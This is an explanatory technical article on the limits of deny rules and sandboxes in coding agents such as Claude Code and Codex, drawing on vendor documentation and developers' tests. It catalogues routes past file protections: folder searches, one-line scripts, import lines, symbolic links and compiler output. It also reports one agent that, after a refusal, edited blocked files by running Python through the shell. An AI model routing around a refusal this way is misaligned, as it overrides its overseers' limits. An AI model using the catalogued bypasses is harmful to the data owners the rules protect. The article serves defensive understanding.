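# Why deny rules do not control what a language model agent reasons over

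## What an agent's context is and what a deny rule controls

A language model agent is software that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. The model takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else, including opening files, running commands and selecting the text the model works from. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, are two examples. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the program that provides the tools and manages the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one step of its work.

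People who run agents often want to keep them away from certain files, such as passwords, personnel records or unpublished research. They usually do this with a deny rule, a setting that tells the harness to refuse tool calls matching a pattern, such as a file path. The rule therefore controls which requests the harness carries out, but the model reasons over its context, and text can get there in other ways.

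Suppose a firm keeps the lowest price it will accept for a job, 4,150 euros, in a file called secrets/pricing.md. Its settings for the agent include the deny rule Read(./secrets/**), which in Claude Code's notation blocks reading anything in the secrets folder. A salesperson asks the agent to draft a quotation for a customer.

### One cycle of the agent

The agent handles the request in a loop, and each pass has the same four steps.

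1. The harness assembles the context. It joins standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends the whole to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer in plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the file customers/brandt.md".
3. The harness checks the tool call against its settings and, if they permit it, runs it.
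4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool.

The harness puts a good deal of text in the context before the model requests anything. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what Codex inserts ahead of the user's first message: a description of the restrictions on shell commands, any instructions from the developer's configuration, further instructions collected from several sources, and a note of the current folder and shell. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file and the start of a memory file (200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first) where it has saved notes from earlier sessions. *Delivery, Not Storage*, a 2026 paper on memory for coding agents, contrasts memory that the model must look up with memory that the harness adds to the context automatically.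 It notes that ChatGPT's memory works entirely in the second way and has no lookup tool. A deny rule therefore has no tool call to match when that memory is loaded.

Whatever enters the context tends to stay there. Codex resends the entire history with every request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A line added in the second cycle is still there in the fortieth, unless the conversation has come close to the model's length limit. Near that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction), which may not preserve the line.

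### Where the rule acts

Suppose the model is looking for prices and requests the read tool on secrets/pricing.md. At step 3 the harness compares the path with the pattern, finds a match and does not open the file. The model receives a rejection message instead of the file's text. Anthropic says it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The rule blocks this read whether or not the model cooperates. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude Code itself enforces the rules, whereas instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts.

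Deny rules also have some effect outside step 3. A rule that names a whole tool, such as the one that runs shell commands, acts at step 1, because Claude Code removes that tool from the context. A rule about a path leaves the tool available. Claude Code also makes what Anthropic calls a "best-effort attempt" to apply path rules to files the user mentions in a message and to the file or selection that a connected editor shares. In these cases the text still comes with a path, which the harness compares with the rule.

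The deny rule does not check text that has been separated from its file path. Suppose the sales folder contains an old email in which a manager wrote that the firm could not go below 4,150 euros. The agent is allowed to open the email because the rule does not match its location, and at step 4 the figure is added to the context. At step 2 the model computes its next words from the whole context, whatever file each part came from, without checking the rule. If the model then presents the quotation as plain text, it makes no tool call, so step 3 does not take place. If it saves the quotation to a file, step 3 takes place, but a rule against reading the secrets folder does not restrict writing elsewhere.

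When someone adds a deny rule during a session, Claude Code applies it from the next tool call onward. If the agent has already read the pricing file, the text stays in the history, and the harness keeps sending it to the model. Resuming the session another day restores that text, along with the text of every other file the agent had read.

### Opening an object and using what it contains

A deny rule is a form of access control, which determines who may open an object. Computer security has long distinguished this from information-flow control, which determines where the object's content may go afterwards.

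The distinction was already familiar in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a tax adviser in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The client has to give the adviser income figures, but the adviser should not be able to pass them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information" and noted that few systems offered it and that their mechanisms were incomplete. Denning was more precise a year later in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, writing that most access controls govern immediate access to objects and ignore the paths along which information can move once a given set of permissions is in force. A user without clearance must not be able to read a file or get its content through someone who has clearance. In the pricing example, the manager's email is such a path, though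 nobody intended it as one.

Access control alone cannot prevent leaks, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. The owner of a file would have to grant access only to programs that will not pass its content on improperly. Identifying those programs requires solving the information-flow problem, which an access check cannot do. For an agent, the difficulty starts earlier, because the email has many legitimate readers and the owner of the pricing file may not know that the email repeats the price.

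People usually judge access controls by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant it to apply during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since permissions can change in between. Similar cases arise when an agent's harness loads files at the start of a session, resumes an old session or automatically re-reads a file that has changed. A harness that checks only the model's own requests misses these accesses and so falls short of the principle.

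Even complete mediation would not keep the firm's floor price from the model. The principle concerns access to objects, and the email is a different object from the pricing file. A harness could check every access to both, apply the rules correctly as written, and still deliver the price to the model. To prevent this, someone would have to write a rule for every object that holds the price, or the system would have to label the information itself and keep the label on every copy.

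Another of the 1975 principles counts against deny rules. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to start from no access and list what is permitted, because users complain when a mistake in that list blocks something they want. When a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, nobody may notice in normal use. For example, an agent that has picked up 4,150 from an email still produces an ordinary quotation.

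### Three readings of "don't read X"

When the firm tells the agent not to read the pricing file, it could mean at least three things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

On the *access reading*, no tool call may open X. This is the reading that a deny rule is built to enforce.

Under the *content reading*, none of X's content may enter the context, whether copied or restated. The manager's email now counts as a breach, and so would a summary that mentions the floor price.

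On the *influence reading*, nothing the agent does may depend on the contents of X. A hypothetical test would replace 4,150 in the file with 3,600, let every consequence of the change take effect, and run the agent again. The quotation should be the same or, since models answer with some randomness, every possible quotation should be exactly as likely as before. Researchers call the formal version of this property noninterference.

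The cases below show how the readings come apart.

| What happens | Access reading | Content reading | Influence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the pricing file with its read tool | broken | broken | broken |
| The agent opens an email that repeats the floor price | kept | broken | broken |
| A manager works out an opening price from the floor and tells the agent to quote it | kept | kept | broken |
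| The agent runs a backup script that copies the secrets folder and prints only "done" | broken | kept | kept |
| The agent runs a script that compares its quotation with the floor and prints "yes" or "no" | broken | kept, for a single answer | broken |

A stronger reading generally implies the weaker ones. If text of X is in the context, the request that the harness sends to the model varies with X, and sending that request is already something the agent does. This is true even if the model might, by luck, write the same quotation either way. So an agent that satisfies the influence reading also satisfies the content reading. The step from content to access depends on how the loop works. When the model calls a read tool, the result joins the context at step 4, so a harness that keeps the text of X out of the context must block any call that reads X.

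The last two rows are the exception, because a program opens the file but the model never sees the text. This violates the access reading but not the content reading. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a practical case in which a coding agent works on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the source files hold unpublished or licensed material models. The compiler must open them to build the program, but the agent must not read them. Roy uses "may not read" to mean that nothing from a protected file may end up in the text the model receives or in the stored transcript. This is the content reading with one exception, since error messages from an ordinary build may quote the line at fault. Roy does not ask for noninterference, which would be impossible because the agent works with the finished program and that program contains the models' numerical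 constants.

The yes-or-no script shows that content and influence are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. One "yes" hardly restates the file, but if the floor is a whole number of euros below 8,192, an agent that halves the remaining range with each trial quotation needs only thirteen answers to find it. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar divide in research on secrecy. Work on cryptographic protocols often treats a secret as indivisible, so that it leaks whole or not at all, while information-flow research counts partial information as a leak. A firm that adopts the content reading has to decide how much partial information to allow. The influence reading removes that decision, but under it the agent could not even use the script to avoid quoting too low.

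GitHub's descriptions of content exclusion, a setting that keeps chosen files from its Copilot assistant, have moved between the influence and content readings. When the feature became generally available, GitHub (2024) promised that the content of excluded files "will not inform" code suggestions in other files or answers in chat. Taken literally, that is the influence reading. Yet GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot may use semantic information from an excluded file, such as type information, if the code editor supplies it indirectly. In September 2026, GitHub extended the setting to Copilot's app and command-line tool. *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (GitHub, 2026) makes the more modest claim that Copilot will not use excluded files as context, which is closer to the content reading and easier to defend.

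### Whom the rule is meant to protect against

Which interpretation the firm needs depends on whether it wants to keep the price out of the model's reasoning, away from the provider and out of the stored transcript, or away from the customer who receives the quotation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, draws similar boundaries, with separate authorisation needed for reading a record, disclosing it to a hosted service and releasing it to an outside recipient.

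The firm may want a quotation based on the work involved and what the customer is likely to pay, without a pull towards the minimum price. If so, it has to keep the minimum out of the model's reasoning, much as one keeps an appraiser from learning the seller's reserve. The control has to come before step 2 and cover every form in which the minimum might appear. A filter on the finished quotation could remove the figure 4,150, but it could not undo the figure's effect on the price offered.

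Confidentiality towards the provider depends on what leaves the firm's machine and what anyone stores. Roy distinguishes the compiler, whose read ends in object code on the same machine, from the agent, whose read ends in a context sent to the model service. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's own disk, so a price that has been in the context is in that file too. A no-retention agreement limits what the provider stores, but the provider still receives the text. A firm could also run a model on its own hardware, since Codex can send its requests to any service that implements the same interface. This would remove the outside provider but leave the local transcript. The model could then use the floor price freely without any breach.

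If the concern is that the customer will learn the floor, a ban on reading may be the wrong control. The agent might do its job better if it knew the floor, because otherwise nothing prevents it from quoting 3,900 euros. The firm needs to check the quotation and any accompanying message or attachment before they are sent. This check can stop the agent from writing "our minimum is 4,150 euros". It is less effective against a customer who keeps haggling with an agent that knows the floor, because each refusal narrows the range of possible floors, as the script's answers did.

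## How a deny rule is matched against a tool call

Anthropic documents the check at step 3 in detail for Claude Code, and several developers have tested it. Claude Code changes every few days, so version numbers matter. Anthropic's permissions guide of 25 November 2026 refers to versions up to 2.1.292, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) listed version 2.1.335 by 3 December.

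### Deny, then ask, then allow

In the November guide, a rule is a tool's name, usually followed by a pattern in brackets that narrows it down. Users keep three lists of rules. Claude Code refuses a call that matches a deny rule, asks the user about one that matches an ask rule, and runs one that matches an allow rule without asking. It checks the lists in that order and stops at the first match, however general the rule is. If the firm denies the secrets folder but allows one file inside it, secrets/published-rates.md, the agent still cannot read that file.

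Users can write an exception into the deny list by starting a pattern with an exclamation mark. In Anthropic's example, one rule blocks every file whose name ends in .env, and a later one exempts sample.env. The exception must come after the rule it limits, in the same settings file, and it cannot unblock part of a folder that a rule blocks as a whole. It would not make the published rates readable either, so the firm would have to move them elsewhere.

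For developers who build their own software on Claude Code, Anthropic lists six steps for checking a tool call, in this order: hooks (scripts that the user sets to run before a tool call), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a function in the developer's own program. Because deny rules come before the permission mode, they still apply in the mode that skips permission prompts. A hook that approves a call cannot override them.

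A developer, a project and an employer can each have a settings file, and a deny rule in any of them overrides permission in the others. The exception is a mod, an add-on that changes how Claude Code behaves. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no organisation-managed settings and the user has not signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

In OpenCode, another coding agent, by contrast, a rule for a particular agent overrides a global one, so whoever writes a global prohibition has to check that no narrower rule overrides it.

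### Where a path pattern starts

The characters at the front of a path pattern determine which folder it starts from. There are four forms, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an edition of the guide from May 2026, sets them out in a table. The November edition is more exact about the single slash. For the firm's secrets folder, the forms work out like this:

| Rule | Starting point | What it blocks |
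|---|---|---|
| Read(//srv/sales/secrets/**) | top of the file system | that one folder, wherever the agent is working |
| Read(~/sales/secrets/**) | the user's home directory | that one folder, wherever the agent is working |
| Read(/secrets/**) | a folder tied to the settings file | in project settings, the secrets folder in the session's main working directory |
| Read(./secrets/**) | the current directory | a secrets folder under whatever directory the agent is in |

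In a Claude Code deny rule, a path from the top of the file system starts with two slashes, whereas Linux and macOS use one. If a user puts `Read(/secrets/**)` in a personal settings file, the rule protects a secrets folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory and nothing in the project.

Below the starting point, one asterisk matches within a single folder or file name, and two match across any number of folders. A bare file name matches at any depth, so Read(.env) blocks every .env file in the current directory and its subdirectories, but not one in a parent directory or another project.

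In several doubtful cases, Anthropic has made Claude Code's deny rules match more broadly than its allow rules. The deny rule Read(secrets/**) covers any folder named secrets below the current directory, but an allow rule with the same pattern covers only a secrets folder directly inside the current directory. Until version 2.1.214 in July 2026, an allow rule for edits in a folder called src automatically approved writes to any folder of that name in the project (Classmethod, 2026). If a pattern is malformed, a deny rule blocks the exact path the user typed, while an allow rule approves nothing.

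Other mistakes leave files unprotected. In *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) notes that Claude Code used to discard rules with parentheses in the path, so agents could write to folders that should have been read-only. That changed in September 2026. Claude Code still accepts a rule such as Grep(docs/**) but never matches a search against it. To keep the text-search tool out of the docs folder, the user has to write Read(docs/**) instead.

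Even a correct pattern covers only the names its author thought of. In *Claude Codeの.envを読ませない設定がどこまで効くのか試してみた*, yakumo_09 searched a Mac for files that an agent should not read and found six .env files in plain text. An extension had also stored an access token under an unrelated name, which someone looking only for .env files would miss. The same extension had written a settings file whose name began with .env but which contained no secrets, so a broad pattern would block it needlessly.

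### What a path rule covers

Besides blocking the Read tool, Claude Code makes a best effort to apply a Read deny rule to files that the user mentions and to the tools that search file names and contents. It also refuses to edit or overwrite a file that the rule blocks, although the tool for editing notebooks (documents that mix code and text) needs its own rule. Since version 2.1.290, Claude Code has hidden blocked names from the folder listings that users attach to a message, and it no longer attaches an image if a rule matches the path the user pasted.

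Deny rules are harder to apply to the shell than to the built-in file tools. The University of Vermont tells its users that an agent can reach their files through either one, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A call to the read tool has a field for the file's path, which the harness can compare with the rule's pattern. A call to the shell tool contains a line of code, and the harness has to work out from the text which files that line will open.

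Claude Code splits a command line into separate commands and looks for those it recognises, including the usual ones for printing or changing a file. It then compares the file names in them with the deny rules. It also checks any file that a command sends its output to or, since version 2.1.257, takes its input from. When it cannot fully parse a line, it asks the user for approval.

Small differences in how a command is written can affect which checks apply to it. In release notes for 9 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the standard commands for copying and moving files would get the same path checks whether the model calls them by name or by full path.

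Anthropic acknowledges two larger gaps. The rules do not apply to a command that reads files without naming them, such as a search through a whole folder, or to a program that opens files itself, such as a Python script. For example, a script in the sales folder that calculates margins could open the pricing file and print the floor price, even if the command that starts the script mentions neither the pricing file nor its folder.

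A user might try to close these gaps by denying the shell commands themselves. Claude Code compares such a rule with the text of the command, but the model can start the same program in other ways. Anthropic therefore warns that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Testing eleven routes

On 30 September 2026, the blogger rulestack tested these limits on Claude Code version 2.1.285 in *Claude Code's Read deny rules let 4 of 11 routes through*. The test project had two denied files and one allowed file, each containing a unique marker string instead of a real secret. Rulestack ran 20 unattended sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and tried 11 routes to the denied text. A route counted as closed only if the marker appeared in neither the model's final answer nor the transcript that Claude Code saves, regardless of what the model said it had seen.

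Seven routes were closed and four delivered the marker.

| Route to the denied file | Covered, according to Anthropic? | Result from rulestack |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files | yes | closed |
| The two search tools | best effort | both closed |
| Three shell commands that name the file | yes, if Claude Code recognises the command | all closed |
| A mention of the file in the user's message | best effort | closed |
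| A shell search through the folder, without naming the file | no | open, 2 of 2 runs |
| A one-line Python program | no | open, 2 of 2 runs |
| An import line in the project's main instruction file | not among the cases listed | open, 2 of 2 runs |
| An import line in a subfolder's instruction file | not among the cases listed | open, 2 of 2 runs |

Neither import route needs a tool call on the denied file, since the harness follows the import itself when it loads the instruction file.

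Two runs are enough to show that a route is open, but they are weaker evidence that a route is closed, and 20 sessions over 11 routes average fewer than two each. Still, the results fit Anthropic's documentation. The matching is ordinary program code, which should treat the same call the same way every time, though which call the model will make is less predictable.

Rulestack also asked for the token without suggesting a method. In both runs, the model's first command searched the folder and printed the token. Claude Code had not refused anything yet, so the model was choosing a convenient way to find a value, not looking for a way around the rule.

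Freitag got a different result with a similar rule. When asked to read the .env file, Claude Code reported that it did not have permission, and it left the file out when Freitag asked for a list of files. The wording of the request probably explains the difference. Asking for a file by name is likely to trigger the read tool, which the rule covers, while asking for a password may trigger a search. A user who tests a new rule by asking for the file will see it work and may trust it too much.

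In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, jankovd reports finding real credentials in the agent's output despite having denied access to the folder that held them. They were listed with file names and line numbers, as in search results. Jankovd was particularly worried because the model's provider retained data for 30 days.

For the 48-run test with fake keys, yakumo_09 chose a criterion much like rulestack's. yakumo_09 counted a leak as soon as a key appeared in a tool's result, and recorded separately whether the model displayed it. The test compares three set-ups (no protection, deny rules, and deny rules with a sandbox). One request, which doesn't hint at looking for secrets, asks the agent to find out why a program cannot connect to its database. The program reads the .env file itself, and its error message prints the whole connection string, including the password. An agent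 doing the job properly would run the program and receive the password without asking for it.

Rules about commands have worked no better than rules about paths. In a test that rulestack published a week earlier, a rule against uploading code to a remote repository blocked 8 of 14 ways of doing so, and 5 of the other 6 reached the remote.

### Links and moving folders

A deny rule can also fail when the file has a second name. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file, so a program that opens the link gets the other file's contents. Suppose the sales folder contains a link called current-prices.md that leads to secrets/pricing.md. If the harness compares only the requested name with the rule, it finds no match and opens the link, and the operating system supplies the pricing file.

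Claude Code has had this flaw more than once. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), it failed to account for symbolic links when checking deny rules. Anthropic fixed the problem (CVE-2025-59829) in version 1.0.120. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described nearly the same flaw, with a fix in version 2.1.7. The 2025 flaw has a severity score of 2.3 out of 10 and the 2026 flaw has a score of 7.5, but the scores use different versions of the rating system. They also rate the loss of confidentiality as low in 2025 and high in 2026.

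Claude Code now checks both the path that the model requests and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, and an allow rule only if both do. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists two later fixes in version 2.1.251, from August 2026. Before that version, the search tools did not apply deny rules to files that they reached through a linked folder. The file tools could also follow a link that someone had swapped in after the permission check but before the tool opened the file. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about the danger of relying on an earlier check. Before version 2.1.268, a rule that named a folder through a link did not protect the same folder under its real name.

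Following links does nothing about copies, which are separate files and lead nowhere else.

A rule can also start to match the wrong folder during a session. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a training project with two repositories, one for code and one for teaching content, each with a folder called content. The code repository's settings included the rule Edit(./content/**), meant to protect its own content folder. Bell Main started a session there and then moved to the other repository to work. A pattern that begins with a dot starts from the current directory, so the rule then applied to the other repository's content folder. It blocked the folder where the agent had to work and no longer protected the one it was written for.

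After the refusal, the agent edited the same files by running Python through the shell. It reported this openly, and later wrote that it should have asked first. Bell Main at first thought the refusal came from a safety filter reacting to the deliberately insecure examples in the course. The real cause became clear only when the agent traced the rule to its source.

A rule against reading the code repository's `.env` file had the same fault. When the session moved, the file lost its protection and no message appeared, whereas the unwanted refusals had at least given Bell Main something to investigate. The obvious repair is to replace the leading `./` with `/`, but she postponed it until she could test it from the main folder, a subfolder and the other repository. The meaning of `/` depends on where a session starts, and this session had started in one place and worked in another.

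### Exclusion files

Many developers would rather list forbidden files in a separate file than write permission rules, much as they use .gitignore to tell Git which files to leave out. In January 2026, a reporter for The Register asked Claude Code how to keep it from reading a .env file. It recommended a file called .claudeignore and said that Claude Code would refuse to read anything listed there. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) reports that this was false. The Register created the file, listed .env in it, and asked Claude Code version 2.1.12 to read the secrets in .env, which it did.

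Listing .env in .gitignore did not help either. Claude Code printed the secrets and advised the user to make sure .env was in .gitignore. A deny rule in the settings file did block the read. Anthropic's permissions guide now states that .claudeignore has no effect and tells users to move its entries into Read deny rules.

This failure occurred because there was no rule to match, not because a rule was matched badly. The user had followed the model's advice, and the product did not show that it was ignoring the file. Asking the agent whether the file was working would not have helped, since the agent was the source of the error. The Register discovered the problem by planting a sample secret and asking the agent for it.

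Docker's agent supports an exclusion file called .agentsignore. According to Docker's *Ignoring files*, the agent uses the nearest such file at or above the working directory and matches its patterns relative to the folder that contains it. Changing to a subfolder therefore does not change which files the patterns cover, whereas it did in Bell Main's session. The agent leaves matching files out of listings and searches and refuses to read, write or edit them. It also hides the exclusion file itself, because the model could otherwise learn from it where the sensitive files are.

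By default, Docker's agent leaves files listed in .gitignore out of listings and searches, but it will still open one on request. Docker considers this reasonable for build output, which is clutter but not secret.

Docker's agent enforces .agentsignore through its file tools and through permission rules derived from the list. The file tools work out which file a path leads to before checking it against the list, so neither a link nor an unusual spelling gets around them. The agent compares the permission rules with the path exactly as the model wrote it, so putting `./` in front of a file name can be enough to avoid a match. Docker calls these rules "best-effort" and relies on the file tools for enforcement.

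Docker promises only that .agentsignore applies to the file tools. An agent with shell access can still print an excluded file, as can any other tool that opens files on its own. Docker describes .agentsignore as a strong default and says it is not a boundary against an agent that is actively trying to reach the files. GitHub makes a broader promise, that Copilot will not use excluded files as context.

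### What the rules achieve and what wider matching costs

Deny rules stop many ordinary reads. In the tests by The Register, Freitag and rulestack, they blocked direct requests for a protected file. They take a line or two to write and, unlike a rule written as prose, they work whether or not the model follows instructions. They may be enough for a firm that mainly wants to keep the agent from opening the pricing file while it browses the project, but they do not guarantee that the price will never reach the agent.

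Anthropic has tried to widen the matching, but twice in September 2026 it had to narrow it again. Version 2.1.259, released on 2 September, applied Read deny rules to file names in many more positions within a shell command, and Anthropic withdrew the change the next day. For users with a rule against reading any folder named "build", Claude Code had begun to refuse the ordinary command for building their project, in every permission mode, because the command contains the word "build". Claude Code also stopped to ask for approval when the agent changed folders and then ran a search, even in auto mode, where a classifier normally makes such decisions.

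In the second attempt, version 2.1.268, Claude Code checked shell lines it could not analyse against the deny rules, and could refuse them instead of asking the user. Anthropic withdrew this on 15 September, in version 2.1.273, and Claude Code went back to asking, because the change was blocking harmless work such as a build with a timer attached.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the harness can check only the text of a command. A word that looks like a file name may not be one, and the files a program opens can depend on data it reads while running. Refusing every ambiguous command makes builds fail, while allowing them all lets some protected files be read. Asking the user avoids both problems, as long as someone is there to answer and examines the command before approving it.

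In *拒否ルールを全部消しても、Claude Code は eval を止めた。守っていたのは別の仕組みだった*, the developer suwa_nobu compared Claude Code versions from before and after the September withdrawal. In 120 runs on versions 2.1.268, 2.1.271 and 2.1.273, using the kinds of command that Anthropic had named, suwa_nobu found no difference between the versions. In the default mode, Claude Code's analysis of shell code stopped the indirect commands before the deny rules took effect, and it still stopped them after suwa_nobu deleted every deny rule.

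The test ran each command three times in the default mode and covered writing to a protected file, not reading one. Nobody was present to approve commands, so those that needed approval failed to run, as did those that Claude Code refused. Checking whether a command is stopped is not enough to test a deny rule, because something else may have stopped it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, which removed that other protection, one of the indirect commands changed the protected file in all three runs.

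Anthropic has kept fixing individual cases. suwa_nobu counted seven releases with permission fixes between 11 and 24 September 2026, then tested seven forms of deny rule on the newest version and found that four still had gaps (*Claude Code の拒否ルールを7つの形で測った。最新版でまだ4つ残っている*).

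## What an operating-system sandbox adds, and what it leaves open

Both gaps that Anthropic acknowledges, the search through a whole folder and the script that opens files itself, arise because Claude Code checks the text of a command before the command runs. That text may not show which files the program will open. A sandbox instead checks access when a program tries to open a file.

An ordinary program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, and the kernel can deny the request. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, each shell command runs under limits that the operating system enforces, through a framework called Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The wording of the command then doesn't matter, because the kernel receives a request for a particular file whether the model typed its name, a script computed it or a link led there.

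The limits also apply to every process that the command starts. For example, if the agent runs the script in the sales folder that calculates margins, and the script starts a second program to fetch the floor price, that program cannot open secrets/pricing.md either, so the script fails. A sandbox that bars the denied files should close the folder search and the one-line Python program, two of the four routes that rulestack found open. The other two, the import lines, should stay open because Claude Code follows them itself without starting a shell command.

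According to Anthropic, Claude Code merges the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration. The firm's existing rule on the secrets folder therefore also applies to shell processes once someone turns on the sandbox, which is off by default. If no paths are denied, the sandbox does little for secrecy, because its default limits are mainly on writing and network connections. A sandboxed command can still read almost the whole computer, including saved credentials. The sandbox does not run on native Windows. On other systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting makes it exit instead.

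### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The built-in tools for reading, editing and searching files run outside it and follow the permission rules. Hooks also run outside it, with the user's full access, and so do local MCP servers (programs that offer the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol), language servers that analyse code, and small helpers such as the status line script. The University of Vermont tells its users in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If the firm blocks the pricing file only in the sandbox's settings, the read tool can still open it.

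Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Users can exempt tools that do not work inside it, such as Docker, and Claude Code applies an exemption when the command's text matches it. Anthropic warns that exempting a script in the working folder lets the agent rewrite that script and then run it with the user's full access. The model may also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without review. A matching allow rule also permits the rerun. Users can turn these reruns off.

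Codex's sandbox is on by default and, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, applies to both the commands Codex starts and its built-in file operations. The default mode restricts writing and network use, but a permission profile can also make chosen files unreadable. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides on agent permissions, warns that if the older sandbox settings are still present, Codex uses those and ignores the profiles.

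Codex users can also write rules that let commands with a given beginning run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes allowing common harmless commands this way without approval. For connectors, which link Codex to other services, OpenAI says that Codex can ask for approval when a tool advertises side effects. A tool that only fetches text may have no side effects to advertise, so calling it may not trigger a request for approval.

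### Fifteen routes to a protected file

Roy, whose coding agent works on the fluid-flow solver with confidential material models, classified fifteen routes by which the text of a protected file could reach the agent. The classification applies to one deployment of Claude Code, in a container with deny rules and the sandbox. A mechanism covers a route if one of its rules refuses it.

| Covered by | Routes | What they are |
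|---|---|---|
| Deny rules and sandbox | 2 | a plain read with a common command; a program that re-encodes the file as text |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | a script that opens the file; two ways of using the shell's own input features; a link; a read nested inside another command; two ways of starting a forbidden program under a different name |
| Deny rules alone | 1 | the built-in tool for reading files |
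| Neither | 5 | a build recipe that prints the file; the compiler, asked to print its input; the version history; an MCP server; a hook |

The sandbox adds a good deal here, because the deny rules alone cover only three of the eight routes. The other five all go through a program that the agent may legitimately start. The version history differs slightly from the others because it holds earlier copies of the protected files, and the version-control tool can print one without using the path that the rules name.

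Most of the classification is based on reasoning from documentation rather than tests. It consists of 60 judgements, one for each combination of fifteen routes and four mechanisms. The fourth mechanism is the instruction file, which states the rule but enforces nothing. The 30 judgements for the container and the instruction file don't vary by route. The container covers none of the routes because the protected files are inside the project folder it exposes to the agent. Of the other 30 judgements, Roy read four directly from the rules, took five from Anthropic's statements about scope and inferred 21 from those statements or from how shells work.

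In a trial on decoy files in July 2026, Roy saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes, the plain read and the re-encoding. Roy never ran the other thirteen, because success against the real files would have disclosed them and a refusal would have tested only one spelling of a command, not the whole class. The second reason is sound, but decoys avoid the risk of disclosure, and a successful read of a decoy would have proved a route open. Nobody else checked Roy's judgements. Some may also be out of date, since Claude Code now checks the files a shell line takes its input from against the deny rules, which could give a second layer of protection to one or two of the seven routes that only the sandbox blocks.

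The history of Roy's deny list is firmer evidence, because it comes from dated revisions of a public configuration. The list protected the same two paths throughout, a folder and a single file. In five weeks of ordinary use it grew from 14 rules to 488, then 540, 556 and 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. Although the number of new names was falling, the list still had an old gap, which the fourth revision fixed without adding any names. The rules had blocked fifteen commands from the folder but not from the file, and nobody had noticed because the script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each path. Roy now generates both sets of rules from one inventory.

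Roy counted 64 commands that Claude Code refused over seven weeks, mostly under rules unrelated to the protected files. Of these, 28 crossed limits on where the agent could operate, and 26 triggered a guard against destructive commands. Only four involved protected files, although Roy's sorting method makes that a minimum. Fifty-four of the 64 were chains of commands with only one forbidden part. Claude Code refused each chain as a whole, so a forbidden deletion, for example, could stop the build that followed it.

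### A rule about who is reading

Roy wants the compiler, but not the agent, to be able to read the protected files. No rule about paths can express this, because the agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account. Processes started from that shell inherit the sandbox's restrictions. This makes the sandbox effective at blocking the agent, but it also blocks the compiler, so the solver does not build. If Roy exempts the build commands from the sandbox, the agent can have the compiler print the files in full.

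The two reads look identical when the program opens the file, but they differ in their purpose and in where the text goes next. Security researchers use the term purpose-based access control for a rule like this, which permits or refuses a read according to its purpose. Roy takes the term from Byun and Li, who in 2008 considered three ways for a database to determine the purpose of a request. It can rely on the requester to state it, which works only if the requester is completely trustworthy. It can register each application under a fixed purpose, which fails for applications that use data for several purposes. It can also try to infer the purpose, which Byun and Li thought hard to do accurately.

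The first two have close counterparts in a coding agent. An instruction file that asks the agent to leave certain files alone relies on the requester, which is the agent itself. Exempting the build from the rules is like registering an application under one purpose, although a compiler can print a file as well as translate it. Byun and Li proposed checking the declared purpose against something the requester does not control. Roy found nothing in Claude Code that could serve as this check, since the agent writes the whole command line that the rules inspect.

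The compiler in this arrangement is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident with another compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. That compiler had permission to write its usage statistics to a system folder, which also held the billing records. A user who could not write there named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

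Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, but could not state which one it was using. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so naming the billing file would not grant access to it. Hardy had also seen each repair make the conventional rules more complicated, until the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

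Capabilities would solve only part of Roy's problem. They could tie the right to read the material models to the compiler, but the compiler would be using that right properly when it opened the files. The leak happens afterwards, when the compiler prints what it read to a requester who isn't allowed to see it.

Roy concludes that an adequate check would need four properties:

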